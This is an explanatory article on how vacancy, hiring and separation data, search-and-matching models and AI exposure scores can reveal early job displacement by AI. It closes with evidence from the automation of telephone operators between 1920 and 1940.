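# What vacancy and hiring data can show about early job displacement by AI

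## How vacancies, hiring and AI exposure are defined

Vacancy and hiring data record the jobs employers are trying to fill and the people they take on. Governments collect these data by surveying employers, and private companies collect a rougher version from online job advertisements. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have searched both kinds of data for early signs that artificial intelligence (AI) is replacing workers. This AI is mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, summarise, answer questions and produce computer code.

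A firm can shrink its workforce without dismissing anybody by not replacing people who leave. If firms first replace workers with AI in this way, vacancies and hires should in principle show it before unemployment does, because a firm looks for someone before it hires, and a job seeker stops being unemployed only once hired. There is some evidence that firms do adjust this way. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed millions of US workers through payroll records. It found that among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen behind, mainly because firms were hiring fewer workers of that age. The paper describes this pattern but does not claim that AI caused it.

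What statisticians count as a vacancy affects whether a cut in recruiting appears in the data. Linking that cut to AI then depends on how researchers decide which jobs AI can do.

### A labour market of 1,050 people

The main official source for the United States is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, or JOLTS. The survey counts a vacancy, which the Bureau calls a "job opening", if on the last business day of the month a specific position exists with work available, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside the establishment. Recruiting can include posting a notice online, putting a sign in the window or asking around.

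A job posting is an online advertisement for a job. Postings match vacancies only loosely because some vacancies are never advertised online, such as a restaurant job advertised only on a card in the window, and a single vacancy may be posted on several websites.

A hire is any addition to the payroll during the month, and a separation is any departure from it. The Bureau divides separations into quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations, such as retirements and deaths. It counts vacancies on a single day but hires and separations over the whole month, so a job that opens on the 5th and is filled on the 20th is counted as a hire but not as a vacancy.

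In an invented labour market, 1,000 people have jobs, another 50 are unemployed and looking for one, and firms have 40 vacancies. During the month, 20 people leave their jobs and firms hire 20. For simplicity, everyone who leaves becomes unemployed and every hire comes from the unemployed.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 50 ÷ 1,050 | 4.8% |
| Vacancy rate | 40 ÷ (1,000 + 40) | 3.8% |
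| Tightness (θ), vacancies per unemployed worker | 40 ÷ 50 | 0.8 |
| Job-finding rate (f), share of the unemployed who find work in the month | 20 ÷ 50 | 40% |
| Separation rate (s), share of jobs that end in the month | 20 ÷ 1,000 | 2% |
| Vacancy yield, hires per vacancy | 20 ÷ 40 | 0.5 |

The vacancy rate follows the official formula, openings divided by the sum of employees and openings. The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring Job Openings in the U.S. Labor Market* puts the actual US rate at 3.7% in December 2000, when the survey began, with a low of 1.7% in 2009 and a high of 7.4% in March 2022. In real markets, unlike the invented one, many hires come straight from another job, so the vacancy yield and the job-finding rate can diverge.

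Suppose some firms buy software that does part of the work and withdraw four of the 40 vacancies. With the yield still at 0.5, hires fall by a tenth, from 20 to 18, while 20 people leave as before. Unemployment rises from 50 people to 52, and the unemployment rate from 4.8% to 5.0%. The rate will keep rising for a while if the vacancies are not restored, but the first month's change is very small and hard to detect in a survey. In a 2026 study for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared unemployment among workers more and less exposed to AI. They estimated that their method could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point.

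They also point out that slower hiring may never show up in the unemployment figures, because a graduate whom no firm hires can stay in education or stop looking for work, and is then not counted as unemployed. They still had a fair reason to choose unemployment as their main outcome. Fewer postings for one role may be accompanied by more openings in a related one, in which case nobody need be worse off. Hiring data therefore show changes sooner than unemployment data but are a poorer guide to harm.

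### Matching and the Beveridge curve

Forty vacancies and 50 job seekers produced only 20 hires because employers and job seekers take time to find each other, and because a bookkeeper can't fill a vacancy for a welder. Economists describe this process with a matching function, which gives the number of hires for any number of vacancies and job seekers. More vacancies lead to more hires, but each extra vacancy adds fewer because it competes for the same people. A low vacancy yield can therefore result from a shortage of workers alone. If the same 40 vacancies and 50 job seekers produced only 15 hires, a shortage of workers would not explain the drop, and economists would say that matching efficiency (m) had fallen by a quarter.

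The Beveridge curve plots the vacancy rate against the unemployment rate, with unemployment on the horizontal axis and one dot for each month. The dots tend to fall along a line that slopes down to the right. In a boom, the dot sits at the upper left, with many vacancies and few people out of work. In a slump, it moves to the lower right. The invented market starts with 4.8% unemployment and a 3.8% vacancy rate, and a recession might move it to 8% and 2%. A general fall in firms' demand for workers shows up as this kind of movement along the curve.

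The curve itself can also shift. If the vacancy rate had stayed at 3.8% while unemployment rose to 6%, the dot would have moved straight to the right, onto a new curve further out (the next section gives the equations). Worse matching between workers and jobs can cause such a shift, and when it lasts, it raises the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains once the business cycle is removed. Shifts can have other causes too. *The Shifting Reasons for Beveridge Curve Shifts* (Barlevy, Faberman and colleagues, 2024) attributes the US shifts between 1959 and 2000 to changes, linked to demographics, in how many people flowed into unemployment, and the outward shift after the Great Recession to poorer matching. The most recent shifts appear to come from changes in how eager workers are to switch jobs. A shift alone therefore can't establish that AI is the cause, since AI would be one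 candidate among several.

### What a firm can do with less need for labour

Displacement is a fall in demand for human labour in a task or occupation because a machine does the work. It need not mean fewer jobs overall. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) draws on an earlier framework by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which new technology also creates new tasks for people and raises demand elsewhere by making production cheaper. These gains may well come later than the losses from displacement.

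If a firm with 100 clerks installs a system that does the work of five of them, it could dismiss five clerks. Layoffs would then rise by five while vacancies stayed the same, so vacancy data alone would not show the job losses.

The firm could instead wait for five clerks to quit and not replace them. It would normally have advertised those jobs, so vacancies and hires are both lower than they would have been, while separations look normal. Vacancy data are best at detecting this form of displacement.

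When a growing firm drops a plan to hire five more clerks, the effect on vacancy data depends on whether it had started recruiting. If it had, five vacancies disappear. If the posts existed only in a budget, no figure falls. Vacancies fail to rise, and a researcher can see that only by comparing the firm with similar ones. The 30-day rule also excludes jobs that start too far ahead. If a firm recruits graduates in spring for a September start and then cancels the intake, its spring vacancy figures stay the same and only the September hires are missing.

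All 100 clerks might also stay, but draft fewer letters and check more of them. JOLTS would not record this change, because the Bureau does not count promotions or transfers within a workplace. Such changes do seem to be happening. Ahn and Carollo find in household survey data that, since language models arrived, workers in highly exposed occupations have become more likely, relative to other workers, to change activities within the same job.

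JOLTS also leaves out freelancers because it excludes the unincorporated self-employed. If a magazine replaces a freelance translator with a chatbot, that displacement won't appear in the survey's figures for vacancies, hires or separations.

Even when an empty post leaves a trace in the data, the data don't show why the firm left it empty. A post that a firm leaves empty because of AI looks the same as one it leaves empty because borrowing has become expensive. Researchers therefore score occupations by how much of the work AI can do, then compare those with high scores to those with low scores.

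### Scoring exposure to AI

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already doing. Most scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about a thousand occupations into nearly 20,000 tasks.

The ratings in widest use come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Human raters, and separately OpenAI's model GPT-4, considered whether a language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. A task scores E1 if the model alone would do it, E2 if it would take extra software built on top of the model, and E0 otherwise. Three occupation scores follow:

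- α is the share of tasks rated E1.
- β is the share rated E1 plus half the share rated E2.
- ζ is the share rated E1 or E2.

For an occupation with ten equally important tasks, two of them E1 and four E2, α is 0.2, β is 0.4 and ζ is 0.6. Most later work uses β, which averaged 0.30 across occupations when humans rated the tasks and 0.34 when GPT-4 did.

The exposure score Eloundou and colleagues use does not measure whether a worker is still needed. Halving the time a task takes might let a firm employ half as many people or let the same people produce twice as much, and they say their score does not distinguish between these outcomes. They also call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and acknowledge that their raters knew language models better than they knew most of the occupations.

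The Anthropic Economic Index is based on how people use AI. For its first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used software to match about a million conversations with Claude to the O\*NET tasks they most resembled. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations. Claude was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in around 36% of occupations, but for three-quarters or more in only about 4%.

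They then split the conversations by how the person was working. In automating use, the person hands over the task, or just relays error messages until the result works. In augmenting use, the person refines a draft with the model, learns something from it, or has it check finished work. About 43% of use was automating and 57% augmenting. This split comes closer to measuring displacement than β does, but it depends heavily on whose use is measured. In 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of use was automating among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, compared with about half in the ordinary chat product.

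In their usage data, Handa and colleagues could not tell whether a question about nutrition came from a dietitian or from someone on a diet, or how the person used the answer. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, raise a related concern that exposure scores based on usage data reflect who chooses a given platform as well as what the work involves.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Michael Webb's 2020 measure, which matches verb-noun pairs in AI patents with those in descriptions of job tasks and so needs no raters or users. For example, if patents often mention detecting fraud, an occupation whose tasks include detecting fraud scores higher. The patents he used concerned machine learning in general, and the measure predates ChatGPT.

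### Exposure is not adoption

AI adoption is actual use of AI by a firm or industry, and it can differ widely from exposure. Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory combined the 2023 ratings with records of work-related Claude use, giving automated use full weight and augmenting use half weight. By β, language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but the combined measure for those jobs was 33%. Authorising drug refills had the top rating in 2023 but never appeared in their Claude data. Laws, software and the need for a human check can all limit use.

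Researchers measure AI adoption by surveying firms or by inferring it from the skills sought in job postings. Ahn and Carollo use the share of postings in which firms ask for AI or machine-learning skills, and find that it corresponds well by industry with a Census Bureau survey of firms' AI use. However, postings give little information about current staff's use of AI, and some mention AI only to warn applicants that software may read their applications.

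One approach is to measure AI exposure by a worker's occupation and AI adoption by the worker's industry, because the people who install AI are often not the people it replaces. For example, a firm may hire software engineers to build a chatbot that replaces customer service staff. Software developers at computer services firms score high on both measures, and waiters score low on both. Hospital nurses have high exposure but work in an industry with low adoption, and the opposite is true of power-line installers.

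### How far the scores agree

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three newer models score the same tasks using the 2023 rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. According to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, published by Yin's own institution, Northwestern University, the exposed share of the average job's tasks ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower. The choice of rater also affected county-level estimates of AI's effect, which were negative and statistically significant with some raters but positive and insignificant with others.

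Some of that spread may reflect progress in AI rather than noise. The 2023 rubric referred to the models then available through ChatGPT, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 family. By mid-2026, Anthropic (2026) was describing Claude models that work on their own for hours. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, object that policy studies still treat the 2023 ratings as current. The ranking of jobs can change along with their exposure scores. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), older models rated tasks about 0.1 lower than their successors, and the role scores from old and new versions of the same model correlated at only 0.54 in one case and 0.36 in another.

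Exposure scores agree much more on the broad division between desk work and physical work than on differences within desk work. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), ratings from three recent models, made with a different rubric, correlate with β at about 0.91 or 0.92, but only at around 0.4 when physical tasks are excluded. The choice of score therefore won't change how a study ranks programmers against cooks, but it may change how it ranks accountants against paralegals. Programmers and cooks also differ in many ways besides exposure. In Anthropic's comparison, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more than those with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to hold a graduate degree, so a downturn that hit well-paid graduates for some other reason could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI.

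## What search-and-matching theory predicts when work is automated

A recession and a wave of automation can both lead firms to post fewer vacancies. To tell them apart, economists also need to know how each would affect job-finding, separations and unemployment. Most use a model that Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides developed in the 1980s and 1990s. It includes search frictions, which are the time and money that firms and workers spend finding each other. Without these frictions, no vacancy would stay open while somebody able to fill it was out of work.

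### From monthly flows to the Beveridge curve

A common matching function sets monthly hires equal to m√(uv), where u is the number of unemployed people and v the number of vacancies, both as shares of the labour force, and m is matching efficiency. The square root gives job seekers and vacancies equal weight. Guimarães and Gil (2020), in *Looking Ahead at the Effects of Automation in an Economy with Matching Frictions*, use the same weights, which they take from an earlier survey of estimates.

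Dividing hires by the number of unemployed people gives the job-finding rate:

f = m√(v/u) = m√θ

Dividing hires by vacancies gives the rate at which vacancies fill, q = m/√θ. This rate is the vacancy yield when every hire comes from unemployment. If tightness doubles, a job seeker's chance of finding work in a given month rises by 41%, while an employer's chance of filling a vacancy falls by 29%.

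Each month s(1 − u) people lose their jobs and fu people find one. Unemployment stops changing when the two flows are equal, so s(1 − u) = fu, which rearranges to

u = s/(s + f)

Barlevy and colleagues compare unemployment to the water in a bathtub. People who lose their jobs are the water from the tap, and vacancies raise the stopper to let water out. The water settles at the level where as much drains out as runs in, which economists call the steady state. With 1.1% of jobs ending each month and about a quarter of the unemployed finding work, unemployment moves roughly four-fifths of the way to its steady state in six months.

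Putting the matching function into the flow equation and solving for vacancies gives the Beveridge curve:

v = (s/m)² × (1 − u)²/u

Vacancies fall as unemployment rises, steeply at first and then more gently. The separation rate and matching efficiency enter this equation only as the ratio s/m, so a rise in separations and a fall in matching efficiency move the curve in the same way.

### What makes a firm post a vacancy

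The curve gives the combinations of unemployment and vacancies that can last. Firms' decisions determine which of them the market ends up with.

Let p be what a worker adds to a firm's revenue in a month, w the wage and r the monthly interest rate. A filled job earns the firm p − w every month until it ends, and the chance of its ending in any month is s. Its value today is

J = (p − w)/(r + s)

If the interest rate is 0.4% a month and 1.1% of jobs end each month, a job that earns the firm $100 a month is worth $100/(0.004 + 0.011), or about $6,670.

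Keeping a vacancy open costs c a month. It takes 1/q months on average to fill, so each hire costs c/q. While that is less than J, another vacancy is worth posting, but every extra vacancy makes all of them slower to fill. Firms stop adding vacancies when

c/q(θ) = (p − w)/(r + s)

If a vacancy costs $1,667 a month and takes four months to fill, the two sides balance at about $6,670.

This condition determines tightness independently of the unemployment rate. On the Beveridge diagram it is a straight line from the origin, which Barlevy and colleagues call the job creation curve. The line is steeper when θ is higher. The market settles where this line crosses the Beveridge curve. If workers become less valuable to firms, the line flattens and the crossing point moves down and to the right, toward fewer vacancies and higher unemployment.

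### Four changes to the same market

The four cases in the table start from a market in which, each month, 1.1% of jobs end and 25% of the unemployed find work, with one vacancy per job seeker. These rates give an unemployment rate of 4.2%, close to the US rate in the mid-2020s. The table's figures are for the new steady state in each case.

| Case | s | m | θ | f | u | v | Hires per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
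| Baseline | 1.10% | 0.250 | 1.00 | 25.0% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.25 |
| A: tightness falls | 1.10% | 0.250 | 0.80 | 22.4% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 0.28 |
| B: matching worsens by 10.6% | 1.10% | 0.224 | 1.00 | 22.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.22 |
| C: separations rise | 1.23% | 0.250 | 1.00 | 25.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.25 |
| D: tightness and separations both fall | 0.88% | 0.250 | 0.64 | 20.0% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.31 |

In Case A, the economy moves along the curve. Unemployment rises by half a percentage point and vacancies fall, so a reader of the diagram would correctly conclude that firms want fewer workers.

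Cases B and C occupy the same point on the Beveridge diagram, with unemployment and vacancies both at 4.7%. In B, the unemployed take longer to find work, though nobody is more likely to lose a job than before. In C, more people need work, but they find it as quickly as ever. The diagram can't distinguish these cases, but data on flows can, because the job-finding rate falls in B and stays at 25% in C.

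Case D is the most misleading. Unemployment hasn't moved and vacancies have dropped by more than a third, so the curve seems to have shifted inwards, which is usually a good sign. Matching efficiency hasn't changed, but an economist who assumed that separations were still at 1.1% would calculate that it had risen by a quarter. Job seekers are a fifth less likely to find work in a given month, and the average spell of unemployment has lengthened from four months to five. The unemployment rate hasn't risen because fewer people are losing jobs. Case D resembles the United States since 2023, where hiring has been weak and layoffs few.

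### Which case automation would produce

A firm that installs software instead of replacing five clerks who leave posts five fewer vacancies. If many firms do this, tightness falls as in case A. With wages fixed, the value of a job, J, has to fall by only 10.6% for tightness to drop from 1 to 0.8. A rise in interest rates or a slump in sales could lower J by as much and move the dot to the same place, so researchers compare occupations by their exposure to AI.

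If the firm dismisses the five clerks, separations rise as in case C.

Mismatch between the jobs that disappear and the jobs that open up leads to case B. Suppose there are 100 job seekers and 100 vacancies, half of each in office work and half in care work, and people look only in their own field. With m at 0.25, firms make 25 hires a month. If automation then leaves 72 people competing for 28 office vacancies and 28 people for 72 care vacancies, monthly hires fall to 22.4. Matching within each field is as efficient as before, but efficiency calculated from the totals alone falls by about a tenth.

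Measured efficiency can fall for other reasons too. A firm might advertise a post and then use software instead, closing the vacancy without a hire. *Automation, Globalization and Vanishing Jobs* (2020) presents a model in which well-matched pairs of workers and firms gain the most from automation, so both sides become choosier and unemployment lasts longer. Data on 92 occupations and 16 sectors in 13 European countries supported this prediction.

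Cases B and C hold tightness at 1 to simplify the arithmetic, but real firms would post fewer vacancies in both cases, because worse matching makes each hire more expensive and more frequent separations make each job less valuable. With wages fixed, the posting condition in case B lowers tightness to 0.8, and the market settles with unemployment at 5.2% and vacancies back at 4.2%. The same calculation for case C gives 5.1% and 4.3%. The two cases remain almost impossible to tell apart, and vacancies have now barely moved from their baseline, so a steady vacancy rate does not guarantee that little has changed.

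Automation through attrition could also end up as case D if separations fell at the same time. When fewer firms are hiring, people who might have quit without another job lined up have a reason to stay. People with jobs are then less likely to become unemployed than before, and most of the harm falls on those trying to find work.

### The effect of expecting automation

Firms hire for the years ahead, so a machine that doesn't exist yet can reduce vacancies today. To see how much, let λ be the chance in any month that a machine takes over the job and leaves the firm with nothing from it. This adds one more way for the job to end, and its value becomes

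J = (p − w)/(r + s + λ)

If firms expect automation in ten years on average, λ is 1/120, or 0.83% a month. The denominator rises from 1.5% to 2.33%, so the value of the job that earned $100 a month falls by 36%, from about $6,670 to $4,290, before any work is automated.

With wages fixed, the job-finding rate falls in proportion to the value of a job, from 25% to 16%. Tightness, the ratio of vacancies to unemployment, falls by a larger proportion, to 0.41. Unemployment rises to 6.4% and vacancies drop to 2.6%, even though separations don't change. On the Beveridge diagram, this would look like an ordinary recession.

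The 36% loss treats "in ten years" as a constant monthly chance of automation. The machine could then arrive within a year, and the early years of a job contribute most to its value. If firms were certain that the machine would arrive in exactly ten years, the job would lose only 17% of its value. The loss is also smaller for jobs that would have ended soon anyway. A job with 10% monthly turnover loses about 7% of its value under the same constant chance, because the firm never expected to keep the worker for ten years. Expected automation should therefore reduce hiring for permanent jobs much more than hiring for short contracts.

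Wages make an even bigger difference. In the standard model, the worker and the firm bargain over what the job is worth to them together, so some of the loss falls on the worker. Cords and Prettner (2018), in *Technological Unemployment Revisited*, write the posting condition with bargained wages as

c/q = (1 − β)(p − z)/(r + s + βf)

where β is the worker's bargaining power and z is the value of being out of work, including benefits and free time. Adding λ to r + s in this equation, with β at one half, lowers the job-finding rate from 25% to about 24.2%. That is a fall of 3% instead of 36%.

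A small pay cut makes up for most of the job's shorter expected life, because the firm's profit is small. If being out of work is worth 70% of what a worker produces, the profit is initially 1.6% of the worker's output. The wage falls by about 0.8%, which raises the profit to 2.4%.

Actual wages probably adjust less than this. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) points out that unemployment and vacancies fluctuate much more relative to wages than standard models can explain. The true effect of a given λ could lie anywhere between the two figures, so a researcher who sees vacancies fall in an exposed occupation should also check the wages firms offer new recruits.

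### When the firm gains from the machine

In the λ calculation, a job's value falls because the firm gets nothing once the machine arrives. This assumption fits a translation agency whose customers will soon use a free chatbot, but not a dental clinic that hires a receptionist now and expects to install a voice agent later. The clinic will still have its front desk and will save the receptionist's salary.

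If the firm gets a benefit worth A at the moment of automation, the job's value is

J = (p − w + λA)/(r + s + λ)

Expected automation then raises the value of hiring whenever A is greater than the original value of the job, which was $6,670 in the example. This holds only if the firm must create the job now to automate it later. A firm that can buy the machine later without first employing anyone has no such reason to hire.

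Guimarães and Gil build a model around this possibility. In it, a firm pays to create a task, assigns it to a worker or a machine, whichever is more profitable, and can later dismiss the worker and automate. Their example is Uber, which treated driverless cars as part of the company's value in its share prospectus. In their reading, Uber is more willing to spend money recruiting drivers now because it hopes to need fewer later.

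In their model, more productive machines increase both job creation and job destruction. The net effect on employment depends mostly on how often a task's suitability for machines changes. Employment tends to rise if a given task's suitability changes about once every four years or less often. When 15% of tasks change in suitability each month, a 1% rise in machine productivity reduces employment by 2.5%. The authors conjecture that AI may make these changes more frequent if it lets software adapt quickly to new tasks, but nobody has measured their frequency for AI.

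More hiring tightens the labour market, which leads workers to ask for more pay and discourages firms from creating some of the new jobs. When Guimarães and Gil stop wages from responding to labour market tightness, employment rises over a much wider range of conditions. Rigid wages increase job losses when firms expect to lose from automation and increase job growth when firms expect to gain.

An older model by Mortensen and Pissarides, from 1998, has a similar tipping point. In that model, new technology makes workers more productive, and firms can pay to update a job's equipment while keeping the worker. Faster technical progress reduces employment if updating costs more than a certain amount.

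### Automating an empty post or a filled one

In the model in *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020), firms automate posts that are already empty. Each quarter, a firm with an unfilled post learns how much a robot to fill it would cost. If the robot is cheap enough, the firm buys it and withdraws the vacancy. Otherwise, it advertises for a worker.

Robots take some posts that people would have filled. But a post that could go to a robot later is worth more to the firm in the meantime, so firms also create more posts. Having the robot as an alternative also strengthens the firm's position when it negotiates pay. When Leduc and Liu fitted the model to US data from 1985 to 2018, the job-creation effect was larger than the loss of posts to robots. In the fitted model, vacancies rise, unemployment falls and wages fall when robots improve. These results are nearly the reverse of the λ calculation,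 although both use the same basic framework.

In their estimates, improvements in robots explain little of the movement in unemployment and vacancies. The threat of automation matters more because it magnifies other shocks. Firms are most eager to automate in a boom, and this threat holds wages down when they would normally rise, so hiring swings more than it otherwise would.

The prediction changes if firms automate jobs that people currently hold. In the online appendix to the published paper (Leduc and Liu, 2023), which describes this version of the model, better robots raise both unemployment and vacancies, much as a rise in separations does in case C. The 2020 draft reports that a version of this kind fitted the US data considerably worse. This is some evidence that firms mainly automated empty posts in the past, though the data come from the decades before language models were in use.

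A further version of the model splits workers into two groups, one that robots replace and one that works with them. This change alone reverses the main result, so better robots slightly raise unemployment and slightly lower vacancies.

### Gains for workers whom machines don't replace

Cords and Prettner study this division in more detail. Their model has two labour markets, one for low-skilled workers and one for high-skilled workers, and nobody can move between them. Robots are perfect substitutes for low-skilled workers and imperfect substitutes for high-skilled ones.

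As robots accumulate, the price of what low-skilled workers produce falls. Fewer firms find it worth hiring them, so tightness in their market falls and their unemployment rises. High-skilled work becomes more valuable, so tightness in that market rises and unemployment falls. Wages move in the same direction as tightness in both markets.

Automation can raise or lower total employment. In the published version, *Technological unemployment revisited* (2021), the high-skilled jobs that robots create outnumber the low-skilled jobs they destroy when the model uses data for Austria and Germany. With data for Australia and the United States, robots destroy more jobs than they create. When workers in the model can acquire skills, employment rises in all four countries.

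Language models may reverse which group is easier to replace, since exposure scores are highest for desk jobs, many of which graduates hold. The mechanism requires only that machines replace one group more easily than the other, so it would predict falling tightness for exposed office workers and rising tightness for some people whose work AI can't do.

This means that studies comparing exposed and unexposed occupations can find a real gap in unemployment that doesn't measure how many jobs the economy has lost. Suppose two groups of equal size start at the baseline, and tightness falls to 0.8 for the exposed group and rises to 1.2 for the other. Their unemployment rates become 4.7% and 3.9%. The gap is 0.8 percentage points, but overall unemployment has risen by less than 0.1 points.

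### AI systems as job applicants

The models discussed so far treat a machine as something a firm buys. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) instead simulates a market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Fofanah argues that buying software and "hiring" an AI system are equivalent, because either way the firm fills a post at a certain cost per period.

The simulated market has fixed wages, 300 people and 25 firms that each start with eight posts. People find openings through a matching function, while each AI system without a job applies to five firms every period. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough, and choose the human if the costs are equal. They also dismiss a worker whenever using AI would save more in wages over 12 periods than the dismissal would cost.

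In Fofanah's simulation, when AI cost 70% of a human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points and 12.2 fewer people had jobs. To separate the effects of hiring and layoffs, Fofanah ran the simulation again with dismissals too expensive to be worthwhile. Human employment still fell by 5.0 jobs through hiring alone, which leaves 7.2 due to layoffs. About 94% of dismissed workers found work again at some point, but their job searches increased competition for openings that AI often filled.

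The effect of price is surprising:

| Cost of AI relative to a human wage | Rise in unemployment (points) | Fewer people employed | Dismissals per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 | 12.2 | 22 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 20.9 | 22 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 22.4 | 0 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 27.7 | 0 |

Cheaper AI harms employment less because firms expand and fill some of the new posts with people. Firms have 312 posts when AI costs 70% of a wage and 277 when it costs the same as a person. At equal cost, firms never dismiss anyone, so all the displacement happens through hiring. Cutting AI applications from five per period to one barely changes this result, and unemployment still rises by 8.5 percentage points.

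Matching efficiency matters much less. Halving it reduces the rise in unemployment from 4.1 points to 3.4, and doubling it increases the rise to 4.8. The elasticity of demand for what the firms sell, which is high when a small price cut brings in many more sales, matters a great deal. Fofanah finds that unemployment rises by 7.2 points at an elasticity of 1.5 but by only 0.3 points at 8, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

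Fofanah says that the parameters are stylised and that the results are not estimates for real markets. The simulated market is odd, with about 32% of people out of work after AI arrives. The supply of AI applicants is also unlimited, so an AI system is always available to fill an opening when no suitable person has applied. Much of the result at equal prices follows from that assumption. Real firms have to set up, test and supervise AI systems, and those costs act like a search friction for AI.

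### Which predictions conflict

| Model | Vacancies or tightness | Unemployment | Main assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected automation (λ), fixed wages | Fall | Rises | The firm gets nothing when the machine arrives |
| Guimarães and Gil | Tightness rises | Depends on the speed of change | The firm keeps the task and can automate it later |
| Leduc and Liu, empty posts | Vacancies rise | Falls | The option to automate makes a vacancy more valuable |
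| Leduc and Liu, filled jobs | Vacancies rise | Rises | Automation ends existing jobs |
| Cords and Prettner, workers whom robots replace | Tightness falls | Rises | Robots lower the price of what these workers make |
| Fofanah | Total posts rise | Rises except where demand is very elastic | AI applicants face no search frictions |

Models disagree most sharply over whether automation raises or lowers vacancies, largely because they differ on who gains from the machine. Vacancies rise in models where a firm must create a post before automating it and then keeps the savings. They fall in models where the benefits go to competitors or customers and the price of the worker's output drops. AI could raise vacancies in some industries while lowering them in others.

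A second disagreement is over whether better or cheaper machines make things worse for the workers they compete with. In Cords and Prettner's model, more robots always hurt low-skilled workers, who can't move into the high-skilled market where the new jobs are. In Fofanah's simulation, a lower price for AI reduces the damage, because people and AI compete for the same posts and people get some of the posts that firms add as they grow.

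Different assumptions about demand explain much of the difference between Fofanah's result and that of the 2020 model by Leduc and Liu, even though machines take unfilled posts in both. In the 2020 model, an extra robot doesn't lower the price of what workers produce, so filling a post with a robot doesn't make it less profitable to hire the next worker. In Fofanah's simulation, each filled post reduces what the firm can earn from another one. When demand is very elastic, this effect almost disappears, and so does the displacement.

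Vacancies in an exposed occupation can rise even as firms automate its work. If firms are automating unfilled jobs, separations should stay normal and the job-finding rate should rise. If they are automating jobs that people hold, separations should rise, and unemployment will rise along with vacancies.

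## What vacancy and hiring records showed in earlier waves of automation

In theory, automation could raise or lower vacancies, so evidence from past episodes matters, but that evidence is patchy. The United States had no lasting official count of vacancies before December 2000, and researchers have had to reconstruct hiring in earlier decades from censuses, newspapers and household surveys.

### Telephone operators, 1920 to 1940

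Until the 1920s, most Americans who made a phone call spoke first to an operator, usually a young woman, who connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Mechanical switching let callers dial for themselves. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, introduced it city by city.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find when cities switched to dial telephone service. They then compared census records from before and after each switch, using cities without dial service as a control group. Their main results come from 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940, usually all at once.

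After a changeover, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators in the city fell by 50% to 80%. Much of that loss was jobs that young women never got. AT&T memos put turnover at up to 40% a year. At that rate, an exchange with 100 operators needed about 40 recruits a year. If machines permanently removed 70 of those 100 jobs, at most 70 women lost a job they held, but the exchange hired 28 fewer women each year, or 280 over a decade. In the working-paper version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) call the change "a near-total collapse in entry-level hiring".

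The loss of operator jobs to dial telephones did not show up in national employment figures. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, even though 32% of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials by then. The network was growing so fast that the remaining manual exchanges added more jobs than dialing eliminated. A local vacancy survey would have detected the losses, but there was none.

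Newspapers announced each changeover, so people at the time knew about the displacement. The Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor surveyed 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, many of them at lower pay after a period of unemployment.

Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, using family trees compiled by genealogists because most women changed their surnames when they married. Operators whose city changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, compared with similar working women nearby and with operators in other cities. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation.

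Despite such high turnover, AT&T probably couldn't have avoided most layoffs, because callers needed a fully staffed switchboard until the day of the changeover. Without that constraint, it could have stopped replacing operators when it began preparing an exchange, two to three years ahead. If 40% left each year, only 36 out of 100 would have remained after two years. A firm that automates a clerk's work a little at a time doesn't need full staffing until the end, so AI may cause fewer layoffs for the same loss of jobs.

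Young women who reached working age after the changeover did better. Their employment rate rose by 0.03 percentage points, effectively no change, while the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points. But the employment estimate has a standard error of 0.43 points, so a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs can't be ruled out at the 5% level.

The figures for other occupations are more persuasive. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists, stenographers or secretaries rose by 0.5 and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Restaurant jobs paid less than switchboard jobs, and the youngest women were the most likely to end up in them. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in young women's wages overall, but they could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

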